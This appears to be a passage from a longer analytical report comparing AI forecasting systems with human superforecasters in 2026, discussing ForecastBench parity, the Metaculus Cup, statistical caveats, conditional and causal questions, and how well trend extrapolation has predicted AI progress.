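The apparent decline in this series may be chance, because the intervals overlap so much, and four quarters are too few to show a trend. Someone who extended the series would have expected the professionals to pull further ahead.

Commentators disagreed about how soon AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver thought it would take 10–15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1–2 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*.

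In February 2026, Metaculus launched FutureEval, a benchmark that gives general language models a standard prompt and tracks their forecasts (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus projected that models would outperform its community by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. That same month, the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median forecasts as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

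In March the superforecasters were still ahead on both dataset and market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched them overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was also the first AI system, apart from an anonymous entry, to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

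"Parity" here means that the tests did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing there is none. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a superforecaster lead at least as large as the measured one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the evidence for equality is weaker.

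Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its two main objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human score comes from a single round of forecasts in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed score. The institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The company also quotes a survey respondent who pointed out that, with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$.

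The market questions are also poor evidence of whether Cassi's system or the superforecasters have better judgement. Forecasters receive the current market price with each of these questions, and either could have done about as well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest.

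The Metaculus Cup is a more direct comparison, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning system, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

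Even this doesn't show that machines are better than the best human forecasters, who may not have entered. Accurate forecasts also earned more points the longer they stood, which favours entrants that can check every question constantly. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He now thinks machines are close to the best human forecasters, though he calls the tournament wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

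Betting profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but a list of the best returns leaves out everyone whose program lost money.

### Questions that the tournaments leave out

The Metaculus Cup covers events over about four months. Governments and companies often want forecasts for ten years ahead, but no AI forecaster has existed long enough for anyone to check its predictions over that period. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage at such long-range forecasts.

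Success at forecasting ordinary questions did not fully carry over even to another kind of forecasting. Decision-makers also ask conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year before its parity result, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

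Causal questions are harder still. A bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then stay bad afterward. A correct forecast that the economy will be bad if the opposition wins could therefore wrongly suggest that the new government would cause the damage. Nobody can rerun the election to find out, so the institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can go back to a saved position, change one thing, and see what happens.

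It is also uncertain how far machines can surpass people at forecasting, because some events may be close to unpredictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film revenues. This could mean that people are already near the limit, but Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, and that the markets' small gain in sports was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

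### Extending a trend or jumping to another task

Extending a measured trend predicted AI's progress in forecasting fairly well. Before the July result, the Forecasting Research Institute's extrapolation put parity on dataset questions around mid-2026 and overall parity around November. AI reached them in May and July, so the errors were a few months at most. Silver's estimate now looks about a decade too late. The panel's medians of 2028 to 2033 also look too late, although no one can score them until AI clearly beats the superforecasters.

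Metaculus's projections look reasonable so far. The Cup result fits the projected April date for passing the community, though it compares individual entrants, not the community's combined forecast. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended the FutureEval trend, added nine months of progress to account for the extra software in specialised systems, and estimated that the best of these systems would match the professionals in about six months. The mid-2027 projection is for general models without that software, so both estimates could be right.

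A trend is useful for prediction only if it is long and precise enough, as the four quarterly contests show. Trends can also change abruptly. More than a fifth of the benchmark curves from before 2021 stayed flat for a long time, then suddenly rose. Extrapolation works best once a task has a stable test, a human baseline and several years of measured progress.

Predictions from one task to another have been much less accurate when the tasks differ a lot. Researchers expected AI to write essays and drive trucks at about the same time, and they grouped mathematics with electrical wiring. Hinton generalized from reading scans to the whole job of a radiologist. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used four abilities instead of one, its single projected date for AI passing top performers became separate dates years apart.

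AI systems that succeed at one task have often succeeded at similar ones. AlphaZero's method, which needs exact rules and a clear winner, worked for Go and then for chess and shogi. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at changing opinions and then at raising money, both of which it could do through text conversation. But these examples come from a list of successes, so they can't show how often an AI succeeds at one task and fails at a similar one.

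A forecast about METR's time horizons will soon provide another test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours takes $\log_2(8/1.5) \approx 2.4$ doublings. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon has, this would take about 17 months at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, or about ten months at the faster rate since 2023. Both rates put the date in 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, so all three groups expect progress to slow down.
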